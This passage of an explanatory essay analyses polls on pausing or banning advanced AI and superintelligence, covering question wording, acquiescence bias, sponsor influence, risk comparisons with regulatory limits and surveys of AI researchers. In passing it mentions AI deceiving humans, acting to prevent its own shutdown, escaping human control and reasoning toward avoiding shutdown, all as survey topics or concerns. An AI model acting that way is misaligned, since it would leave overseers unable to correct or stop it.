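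Public First's pause option included the reason that AI is already good enough. Someone who finds today's chatbots unreliable but fears more powerful ones could agree with the pause and disagree with the reason. As Digi24 and Irtafax describe it, the option also had no end date or condition for resuming, so some supporters may have had six months in mind and others several decades.

The AI Policy Institute's poll has the clearest evidence that support for a ban depends on the alternative. The institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition.

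The institute found the same pattern with local data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Support for a ban on them was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. The institute worded the ban identically in both questions, so the change in the alternative must explain the 19-point fall, apart from chance.

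These results suggest that only about a fifth of American voters prefer a halt over strong regulation. But the standards option may have had an unfair advantage, because it included guardrails that would prevent AI from escaping human control. Governments could at least attempt a ban, but nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence. Some of the 66% would presumably switch if they learned this, though the poll cannot show how many.

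Voters may also have thought the ban too broad, because it would have covered every system more powerful than today's, including a slightly better translation program. When the institute asked only about AI smarter than humans, 82% agreed that companies should not build it until they can show that they can control it. That narrower rule is a conditional pause on superintelligence, and a person can consistently support it while rejecting the broad ban.

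Wording can also matter when the proposal hardly changes. After the pause letter of 2023, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a more neutral version of the question and found 51%. Differences between the samples may account for some of that drop. It is still small compared with the AI Policy Institute's 42 points, which suggests that neutral wording reduces support for a pause much less than offering an attractive alternative does.

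Results also depend on how pollsters treat people with no opinion. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March and offered "not sure" as an answer. In that survey, 57% thought AI was moving too fast, 26% thought the pace was right, 2% thought it was too slow and 15% were unsure. Without the unsure respondents, the 57% would be 67%, slightly above AP-NORC's 64%. AP-NORC's three answers on pace add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody undecided. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly a third did not say whether a slowdown would be good or bad. That helps explain why its 55% is lower than AP-NORC's figure, although some people may also think AI is moving too fast without wanting it slowed.

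### AI in general and superintelligence

People answer differently about "AI" than about machines that outperform every human. In everyday speech, AI includes chatbots, translation and the software that recommends films, so stopping it would partly mean giving up products people already use. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October 2026 found that 57% of Americans considered AI bad for society, but 50% considered it good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That half of the public would lose something they value if AI stopped completely, which may be why so few of YouGov's respondents chose that answer, though neither pollster tested this explanation.

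Bryson Gillette asked the same people about expert-level and superhuman AI. The share who wanted a permanent ban rose from 17% for expert-level AI to 30% for superhuman AI, and the share who would not allow development under current conditions rose from 57% to 64%. Differences between samples therefore cannot explain the increases.

They also knew more about the subject than the respondents in a typical poll. Bryson Gillette described each kind of AI and then asked them to rate lists of benefits and risks. For superhuman AI, the benefits included an end to disease, ageing and death, and the risks included loss of control and human extinction. The descriptions included supporters' claims of "enormous benefits" and critics' warnings of "extreme risks". But in describing superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette also told respondents that many researchers expect a rapid transition from expert-level systems,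 perhaps within weeks, and did not mention researchers who doubt this.

If the survey covered topics in the same order as the published report, respondents had thought about extinction several minutes before they chose a position. Their answers may represent what Americans would think after a short briefing, but they are a less reliable measure of what Americans think on an ordinary day.

In September 2026, Reuters and AP-NORC asked about AI development in general. Public First asked about pausing further development, without saying how advanced a system had to be for the pause to apply. Only Data for Progress asked about superintelligence by name, and its question combined a ban on it with a pause on other advanced AI. The September polls are therefore good evidence that Americans want AI development to slow down, but much weaker evidence about whether they want anyone to build AGI.

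### People who agree with both sides

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which is called acquiescence bias. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a March 2026 Ipsos survey that may be an example. 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with the advancement of AI, so at least 42% agreed with both. Someone could sincerely believe both if they want AI to advance more slowly but expect it to keep advancing and feel obliged to learn it. But an advocate of restraint could accurately quote the first figure and an AI company the second.

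The 82% figure for agreement that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control may also be too high. The AI Policy Institute put two other statements about control to voters in the same form, and 84% and 86% agreed. Support was lower, from 59% to 78%, in its eight questions about federal oversight, which asked voters to choose between two policies or to support or oppose one. The three statements may simply describe more popular ideas, such as an off switch. But none of them included an opposing argument, and disagreeing with a sensible-sounding statement takes more effort than agreeing with it.

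Bryson Gillette's survey contains a better test, because the same people answered in two formats. Respondents chose one position on each kind of AI and also rated several approaches to development separately. They could support as many approaches as they liked, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development while 64% supported an immediate pause. At least 37% therefore supported both, although development can't be slow and paused at the same time. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or approved of anything that sounded cautious.

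People who did badly on the survey's quiz about AI were especially inconsistent. When they rated unrestricted development separately, 39% supported it, but when they had to choose one position, only 21% to 23% wanted companies to develop advanced AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. This group was 15% of the sample, or about 300 people, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The gap still suggests that some people who know little about AI will support both a halt and unrestricted development if a pollster asks about each separately.

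Acquiescence bias is probably weaker when people have to choose between opposing policies, so the forced-choice and single-position questions are better guides to how much restraint people want than the agree/disagree questions. The 64% who would not allow superhuman AI under current conditions is therefore stronger evidence than the 82% who agreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement. The 68% in the Data for Progress poll is harder to judge. That question asked about a single proposal, which could inflate support, but the AI Policy Institute's three support-or-oppose questions drew 59% to 71%, no more than its forced choices did.

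### China and the cost of caution

Most respondents still seem to prefer caution when a poll question names China, although opponents of restraint often argue that a slowdown would let China take the lead. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, about eight in ten preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. When Reuters and Ipsos offered a similar choice without naming China, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In an AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, a large majority of American voters were sceptical that competition with China justified a race without domestic regulation.

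But people answering these questions could choose safe and responsible development and still assume that the United States would stay ahead. Public First made the trade-off more explicit by asking whether people would let their country fall behind others in AI for the sake of safety. In Canada and the UK, 53% said they would. Almost half of the Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said the United States must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

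The drop from 73% to 53% partly reflects different countries and different questions, so it does not measure the effect of mentioning China. Measuring that effect would require putting the same question to two random halves of a sample and mentioning China to only one half, which none of these pollsters did.

Answers to other AP-NORC questions suggest that Americans care about competing with China on AI, but less than they care about keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten said human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Republicans put more weight on competition than Democrats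 did.

Republicans' answers also depend heavily on the question. Data for Progress found 63% of Republican voters in favour of the pause and the ban, and AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. When Public First offered continued development as an alternative, 44% of Trump voters chose the pause and 40% chose to continue. Trump voters and Republicans are not quite the same group, but support for restraint on the American right seems less firm than it appears in the Data for Progress poll.

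### Sponsors and samples

Several of these surveys come from organisations with a view to promote, and in each case the headline suited the sponsor or the politicians whose proposal the pollster was testing. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe, and its summary highlights the 64% who wanted that or something stricter. The AI Policy Institute "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment", as Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) noted when the group published its first survey. The institute's 2026 report presents mandatory standards as the public's choice over both a ban and no regulation. Data for Progress asked about a bill by two progressive politicians and found strong support for it.

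That does not mean that anyone falsified the answers. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and it reports that the results closely matched its own. The match is reassuring about the institute's panel, but it can't rule out slanted questions, because YouGov used the same words. A sponsor can influence the result before anyone is polled, when it decides which policies to ask about and how to describe them.

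News organisations have less of a stake in a particular policy, and their polls also show that Americans favour slowing down. But they paid for milder questions, about slowing and speed, while the Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Institute and Data for Progress asked about bans and proof of safety. No news organisation in the table asked whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, so the 30% estimate for a permanent ban rests on one survey from a group that wants restraint, taken almost a year before the warnings of September 2026.

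The Future of Life Institute also found that 72% of people with high scores on Bryson Gillette's quiz on AI knowledge would not allow superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But the quiz questions were about what AI can already do, including whether it can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and "yes" counted as correct. People who already thought AI was dangerous would have done well on those questions even if they knew little else about it. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, although they may have been overconfident. The survey is therefore weak evidence that learning about AI makes people want to stop it.

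News reports can exaggerate a result too. Digi24 wrote that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted development suspended. A Greek report on the same poll, To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), more accurately described a plurality, the largest group but not necessarily more than half. Support for the pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in the UK. Even the UK figure doesn't establish a majority, because the margin of error was 2.2 points.

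How pollsters find their respondents also matters. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random from the population, while the AI Policy Institute used people who had signed up for online surveys. Their polls found opposite age patterns. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, which also used a randomly recruited panel, found that 65% of people under 30 considered AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The three polls asked different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the differences are still a reason to distrust claims about which generation wants restraint, particularly claims based on a single opt-in panel.

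In three polls that used different panels in different months, more than half of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, so the general result does not depend on one recruitment method. The share was 57% in Blue Rose's poll, 64% in AP-NORC's, and 71% in a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll of Americans, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

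### Outside the West

The six countries in Public First's September poll have only about 8% of the world's population. Elsewhere, people tend to feel better about AI. Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026), finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans expect less of AI and are more sceptical.

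People who like AI may still worry about it. In June 2026 Public First published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That figure combines rich and poor countries, so we can't tell from it how worried people in India or Nigeria are.

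Trust in government may also affect how much restraint people want. People who expect regulation to work have less reason to demand a halt, though they might also trust their government to enforce one. In a study by the accounting firm KPMG that Axios cited in 2023, 86% of people in China and 70% in India were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in the UK. Chinese respondents may, however, hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster.

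None of these international findings measures support for a pause or a ban. Positive feelings about AI are weak evidence of opposition to either, because someone can enjoy a chatbot and still oppose building a superintelligence. The lack of data on China matters most for the argument about racing. American pollsters have repeatedly asked whether the United States should slow down if China does not, but those polls do not show whether Chinese people would want to slow down too.

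## Why does hearing of the danger lead people to say "don't build it"?

Pollsters usually ask how much restraint people want on AI but seldom ask why. Someone who hears that AI's builders fear extinction may think the risk is far above what other industries are allowed to impose, or resent that nobody asked for the public's consent. They may also distrust the companies or feel that AI offers ordinary people little. People outside the field may be comparing AGI with a world that doesn't have it, and some people think creating it is wrong in itself. Extinction may also have little to do with the reaction, and people who support a ban may dislike AI because of jobs, data centres or its effect on children.

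People's reasons for saying "don't build it" affect what would change their minds. Someone who objects to the size of the risk should accept AGI once it is safe enough, but someone who thinks creating it is wrong in itself would still object.

### A risk no other industry could impose

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If the chance is exactly 10% and the yearly risk, p, is constant, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9, so p is about 1.05%, or 1 in 95.

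In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial safety, published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. When an activity exposes the public to danger for the benefit of society as a whole, HSE considers a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. In June 2025 HSE wrote that it had no intention of changing the framework's principles.

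| Risk to one person | Chance of death per year |
|---|---|
| Domestic gas in Great Britain, 1994–99 | 1 in 1,510,000 |
| HSE's threshold for "broadly acceptable" | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE's limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extinction, at 10% in ten years | About 1 in 95 |

Hubinger's estimate is therefore about a hundred times the limit for the public and ten times the limit for workers. HSE puts the background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime, so by Hubinger's estimate AI would roughly double that risk.

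HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It considers the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. A 1 in 95 chance of everyone dying would be about fifty times that limit.

This comparison has serious weaknesses. The 10% is one man's judgement, whereas the gas figure comes from counting deaths. The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay constant, since Hubinger worries more about future systems than current ones. HSE calls its limits guidelines and admits that they "rarely bite", because public concern often matters more than the numbers in deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

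But the risk could exceed the limit even if Hubinger's estimate is much too high. The limit of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.1% over ten years, so he would have to be overestimating the danger a hundredfold for the risk to fall to that level. Even below the limit, HSE expects companies to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

An Australian survey suggests that many members of the public share the intuition behind HSE's guidelines. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of the 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Most supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

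The 94% is the weakest of these results, because respondents give up nothing by demanding high standards. The question about a ten-year delay included a drawback but, as Noetel describes it, left out people who might die waiting for new medicines. The last question is the hardest test because it offered enormous benefits. Half of the respondents still refused, and the other half accepted the risk or were unsure. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 1% risk would be about a hundred times HSE's annual limit for the public. Some people may therefore tolerate more danger than a regulator would if the reward is large enough.

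### Dread and consent

People can also reject a technology without estimating its risk. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated many hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they seemed. Most of these qualities fell into two groups. The first, dread, includes seeming uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the risk. The second, unfamiliarity, includes being new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted it regulated. Experts mostly judged a hazard's risk by how many people it was likely to kill in a year.

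Slovic's work predates modern AI, but a superintelligence that escapes human control would have nearly all of these qualities, while a film recommendation system has almost none. This may partly explain why a permanent ban on superhuman AI has much more support than stopping all AI. It would also explain why a warning can alarm someone who has no opinion on whether the probability is 1% or 10%. Slovic argued that the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts' death counts leave out, so he did not consider such reactions simply irrational.

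Consent is one of those concerns. Slovic discusses an estimate by the engineer Chauncey Starr that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards others impose on them. Later studies found that control, familiarity and fairness also influenced what people would accept, so choice alone does not explain the difference. HSE's risk limit for workers is ten times its limit for the public, which fits the same intuition, since workers agreed to do the job.

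AI developers would die in an extinction too, but they chose to work on AI and receive salaries and shares for it. Someone who never used a chatbot would face the same risk without having made that choice or being paid. One reader of Cal Newport's essay complained about the lack of a vote.

It is hard to tell how much consent matters apart from the size of the risk. If consent were the main issue, many objectors would accept AGI if a fair referendum approved it, even with the danger unchanged. A pollster could test this by telling half of a sample that their country had voted to allow AGI and not mentioning a vote to the other half.

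### Distrust of the companies

Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When he asked what stops people using AI, 32% chose distrust of the companies making it, though more (57%) chose privacy.

The best evidence on whether distrust leads people to support bans comes from a Sentience Institute survey of 1,099 American adults in the summer of 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. Three statements measured support for slowing AI down, and three measured support for bans on smarter-than-human AGI, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the responses to estimate how trust and perceived risk predicted support, after controlling for traits such as age, income and politics.

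The table gives their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. In the first row, for example, support for slowing AI down was typically 0.27 standard deviations lower among people whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher.

| Predictor | Slowing down, before adding perceived risk | Slowing down, after | Bans, before adding perceived risk | Bans, after |
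|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. The model explained between 20% and 28% of the variation in people's answers without it and 46% with it. Once perceived risk was included, trust in the companies no longer predicted support for bans. Bullock and colleagues suggest that this trust may matter mainly because it affects how dangerous people think AI is. On that interpretation, people who distrust OpenAI are more likely to support a ban mainly because they expect the company to build something dangerous.

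The survey can't confirm this, partly because its measures of trust and risk overlap. One of the three questions about trust in companies asked whether AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. Someone who answers no has already described a risk, so it is unsurprising that trust predicts less once the model includes perceived risk.

The format of the questions may also exaggerate the link between perceived risk and support for bans. Every statement about risk or bans expressed concern, so people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both. One of the three statements about slowing AI down opposed doing so, which would partly cancel the effect of that tendency. Consistent with this, perceived risk predicted support for slowing down less strongly than it predicted support for bans.

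*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of public preferences on AI regulation with 14,239 observations, suggests that distrust is not a universal explanation. People with high trust in technology companies leaned the same way on regulation as people who saw AI as high-risk, though much less strongly. In the Sentience Institute survey, by contrast, trust in AI companies and perceived risk were associated with opposite views on slowing AI down.

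Bullock and colleagues also found that people with more trust in the government wanted more restraint, which makes sense if they think officials could enforce it. The finding also suggests that many supporters of restraint are not hostile to institutions in general. Distrust of AI companies is a better argument for putting someone else in charge of safety than for a permanent ban, which would stop trustworthy developers too.

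### Little benefit to ordinary people

People accept some danger from cars and electricity because both are useful. If AI seemed useless, even a small risk would be too much. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 American adults how risky and how beneficial AI would be (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The table shows the share who chose one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale.

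| AI's effect on | High risk | High benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| The average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| The respondent personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

Americans see AI's risks and benefits to themselves as roughly equal. Another 43% expected AI to be "somewhat" beneficial to them, so most people expect some personal benefit. They are much more negative about its effect on society. The belief that AI's harms to society outweigh its benefits is therefore a better explanation for wanting to stop AI than a lack of personal benefit.

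These answers may not apply to AGI. In their survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers gave self-driving cars, face recognition in photo applications and film recommendations as examples of AI. The benefits that developers promise from AGI are much larger and more speculative. Noetel's question about climate change and longer lives involved benefits on that scale. Half of his respondents still refused a 1% risk, so at least those respondents did not refuse because the benefits were too small.

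### Different starting points

Many insiders accept that the danger is real and keep building, so estimates of the risk cannot fully explain the disagreement. Hubinger and Samuel Marks stayed at Anthropic after saying publicly that AI could kill everyone. The public might react differently from insiders because the two groups compare AGI with different alternatives.

Outsiders usually compare building AGI with a world without it. On Hubinger's estimate, building it adds a 10% chance of extinction to a world that would otherwise face none from AI, so the builders need an extraordinary justification. Insiders often assume AGI is coming whatever they do. If they believe a less careful company would create, say, a 15% risk, their own 10% looks like an improvement, and quitting looks irresponsible. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous a project is and still disagree about whether to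 continue it.

This explanation fits the behaviour of the Anthropic employees, but there is little direct evidence for it. Insiders also have careers and money at stake, which could lead them to the same conclusion. Noetel's question about delay offers a partial test because it assumed that advanced AI would arrive eventually. Most people still wanted to wait, so their support for restraint did not depend on imagining that AGI would never exist. However, the question also assumed that a delay would work, which many insiders doubt.

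A better test would be to tell half of a sample that other countries will build AGI within ten years whatever their own country decides. If people outside the field who heard this became much more willing to build, then different assumptions about whether AGI will be built anyway would explain a good part of their disagreement with people in the field.

### Whether creating AI is wrong in itself

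Joseph Weizenbaum thought some uses of computers would be wrong even if the computers worked perfectly. Eom and colleagues tested a broader version of that view and found that most Americans did not share it.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create AI | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
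| Creating AI is a matter of right and wrong | 24.2% | 36.8% | 39.0% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |

In one survey, about a quarter of Americans agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits, a large minority for such an absolute position. But only about 7% strongly agreed, and some of the others may have agreed out of habit. 61% also supported research involving AI.

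More people have a vaguer moral unease. Eom and colleagues found that 59.4% expected the use of AI in science and technology to "cross boundaries that should never be crossed". That is more than twice the share who called creating AI wrong, which means many of the people who expect AI to cross these boundaries don't think it wrong to create. They may want rules that keep AI within such boundaries.

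The 26.5% may not be the same sort of people as the 30% who wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI in the Bryson Gillette survey, though the figures are close. Eom and colleagues described everyday AI, and more people might object on principle to creating a mind superior to their own. Someone might also want a permanent ban without any moral objection, because they believe nobody will ever make superintelligence safe. A strict moral objection cannot explain support for a conditional pause, since people who think building superintelligence is wrong in itself would still oppose it if it were proven safe.

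### Or do people just dislike AI?

All of these explanations except the moral one assume that people object to AGI at least partly because of the danger. But people may have disliked AI already. A parent who hates what chatbots are doing to homework, or an illustrator who has lost commissions, may support any proposal to ban AI, including one that mentions superintelligence.

Australian polling gives this explanation some support. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) puts that majority at 65%, up from 57% in 2023. Only 25% believed that AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years. So at least 40% believed that AI creates more problems than it solves without believing in that risk. Roy Morgan did not ask whether they wanted a ban, but their view of AI could easily lead them to support one.

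The Sentience Institute's survey shows a similar pattern. Americans' average agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction was 3.86 out of 7, slightly below the neutral point of 4, but their average support for a ban on smarter-than-human AGI was 4.66. They were more worried about harm to people in the United States (4.94) and to future generations (5.07). They also supported a ban on sentient AI slightly more than a ban on AGI, although a sentient machine need not be dangerous. This preference is easier to explain as discomfort with AI than as fear of extinction.

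Some people may say "don't build it" because they are anxious about technology in general. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) notes that people who find one kind of technological hazard threatening tend to fear others as well. A high score for perceived risk may therefore partly reflect this general anxiety. If it does, the link between high scores and support for bans would not show that people had weighed the danger of AI in particular.

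But the low score for extinction is weaker evidence than it looks. The statement was that AI is "likely" to cause extinction, and a person who puts the chance at 10% should disagree with that. The same person could still reasonably support a ban, because 10% is far more risk than regulators allow any other industry.

General dislike of AI also doesn't explain why people are more opposed to more powerful AI. Bryson Gillette's respondents were much more likely to want a permanent ban on superhuman AI than on expert-level AI. Expert-level systems would already threaten most skilled jobs, so fear of unemployment is unlikely to explain much of that difference. Fear of extinction or loss of control, which the survey had described to respondents, is a more plausible cause. Dislike of AI probably explains much of the support for slowing it down, while the additional support for banning superintelligence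 probably comes more from fear of a catastrophe.

Existing data could help test this. The Sentience Institute survey is public, but Bullock and colleagues combined its statement about extinction with three about other harms into a single measure of risk. A researcher could separate the four statements and see which predict support for an AGI ban. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a questionnaire in which people estimate how likely extinction is in the next decade or two and choose whether to accelerate AI, maintain its pace, slow it or pause it indefinitely. If many people who put extinction near zero still choose the pause, something else is motivating them. The extinction slider starts at 0%, though, so people who skipped the question might look like sceptics.

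Neither dataset can prove what causes support for a ban, because people who dislike AI may exaggerate its dangers. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could ask one randomly chosen group to assume that AGI is certain to remain under human control but will eliminate most jobs, and another to assume that jobs are secure but there is a 10% chance of extinction, then ask both groups the same question about a ban. If support were just as high in the first group, proof of safety would do little to make the public accept AGI.

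Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates of the risk at the Harvard event also tended to become more confident in them, but the survey had no question about stopping AGI. A new version of the event could test whether learning about the extinction risk makes people want to stop. Researchers would randomly assign people to the event or to a talk about jobs, and ask both groups before and after whether AGI should be stopped.

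## What do AI researchers think should be done?

AI researchers seem less willing than the public to permanently rule out building a kind of AI, even though many of them think AI could kill everyone. In a survey from December 2024, about half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster. Many want slower development. But few surveys have asked researchers whether anyone should build AGI, and the closest ones were small or asked a slightly different question. Safety researchers are a small minority of the respondents.

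### The same questions for both groups

The closest comparison is a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). Both groups answered the same questions about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive and feel.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
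|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | – | 66% |
| Governments should regulate it immediately | 66% | – | 41% | 40% |
| Developers should start adding safeguards now | 85% | – | 68% | – |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 14% | 46% | 25% |

The public was more than twice as likely as researchers to say that developers should never build such AI. But more of the public opposed a government ban than supported one. Some people apparently think developers shouldn't build a technology but don't want a law against it. Among researchers, 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, compared with 70% of the public.

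Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' forecasts of when this kind of AI would arrive, so the groups didn't disagree because the public expected it sooner. The median respondent in both groups thought it was 50% likely by 2050. The public expects slower progress in AI's abilities than specialists do. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public therefore seems to want more restraint despite expecting slower progress, perhaps partly because it sees more danger.

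The "never build" statement covers only AI with subjective experience, so it doesn't measure opposition to AGI. A researcher could object to creating a machine that suffers and still want to build an AGI that feels nothing. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, while most researchers thought AI could do each of these jobs without it. Many members of the public may therefore have taken the statement to be about very capable AI in general, and researchers may have taken it to be about a special case that developers could avoid.

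### Halting AGI research

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked in a survey whether AGI research should be halted until people could fully control the resulting systems. A majority of respondents reportedly opposed a halt. Later that year, Bryson Gillette asked American adults a similar question, and 57% said they would not allow expert-level AI under current conditions.

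The results differ partly because the questions were worded differently. AAAI asked about research, which includes theory and experiments on small models, whereas Bryson Gillette asked about development. A researcher might also consider it impossible to "fully" control any complex technology. In addition, many of AAAI's respondents would have been supporting a stop to their own work or that of their colleagues.

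They also doubted that AGI was close. According to Barfield's report for the news agency AFP, respondents agreed that "scaling up" LLMs, or making them larger and training them on more data, was unlikely to produce AGI. To someone who believes that, a halt would stop a great deal of science to prevent a distant danger. It would be useful to know how many respondents would change their answer if they became convinced that current methods could produce AGI.

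Researchers can oppose a halt without favoring speed. Tech Brew (2025) described a survey in which four in ten AI researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Disagreeing doesn't necessarily mean wanting a slowdown, because someone can reject maximum speed and be content with the current pace. AP-NORC gave Americans that option in its survey, and 27% thought the pace was about right, while 64% thought it was too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times.

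### Whether people could switch it off

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people working in AI when "we should build AGI". They could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

There was little agreement within or between professions. Most safety researchers, the group most worried about AGI, chose "eventually, but not soon" rather than ruling it out forever. People in industry were more divided, and about a third preferred rapid development.

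The survey also measured beliefs that might explain these preferences. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
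| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Views on the off switch closely followed views on when to build AGI. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the first statement 3.4 on average, while those who wanted nobody to build it rated it 1.8. This makes sense, because a reliable off switch would let engineers build a faulty system, observe what goes wrong and try again. Without one, building AGI before solving alignment is much harder to justify.

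The survey can't show that beliefs about the off switch cause people's preferences. Someone who wants AGI for other reasons may find it comforting to believe that the switch will work. Field found that people who thought they could turn AI off were also more likely to see future AI as a tool without goals of its own and to consider the risks overstated.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that nearly any goal gives an advanced AI system a reason to avoid shutdown. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. But people who already take the danger seriously have more reason to read about it, so their concern may explain their familiarity. Safety researchers knew slightly less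 than their colleagues about conventional machine learning.

The differences between professions are based on very few people's answers. The averages in the table are consistent with groups of only 7 safety researchers and 14 people in industry, so one or two different answers could noticeably change them.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers about extinction since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes its first survey, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" effect on humanity, such as extinction. The survey took place years before ChatGPT, so the concern predates the recent publicity.

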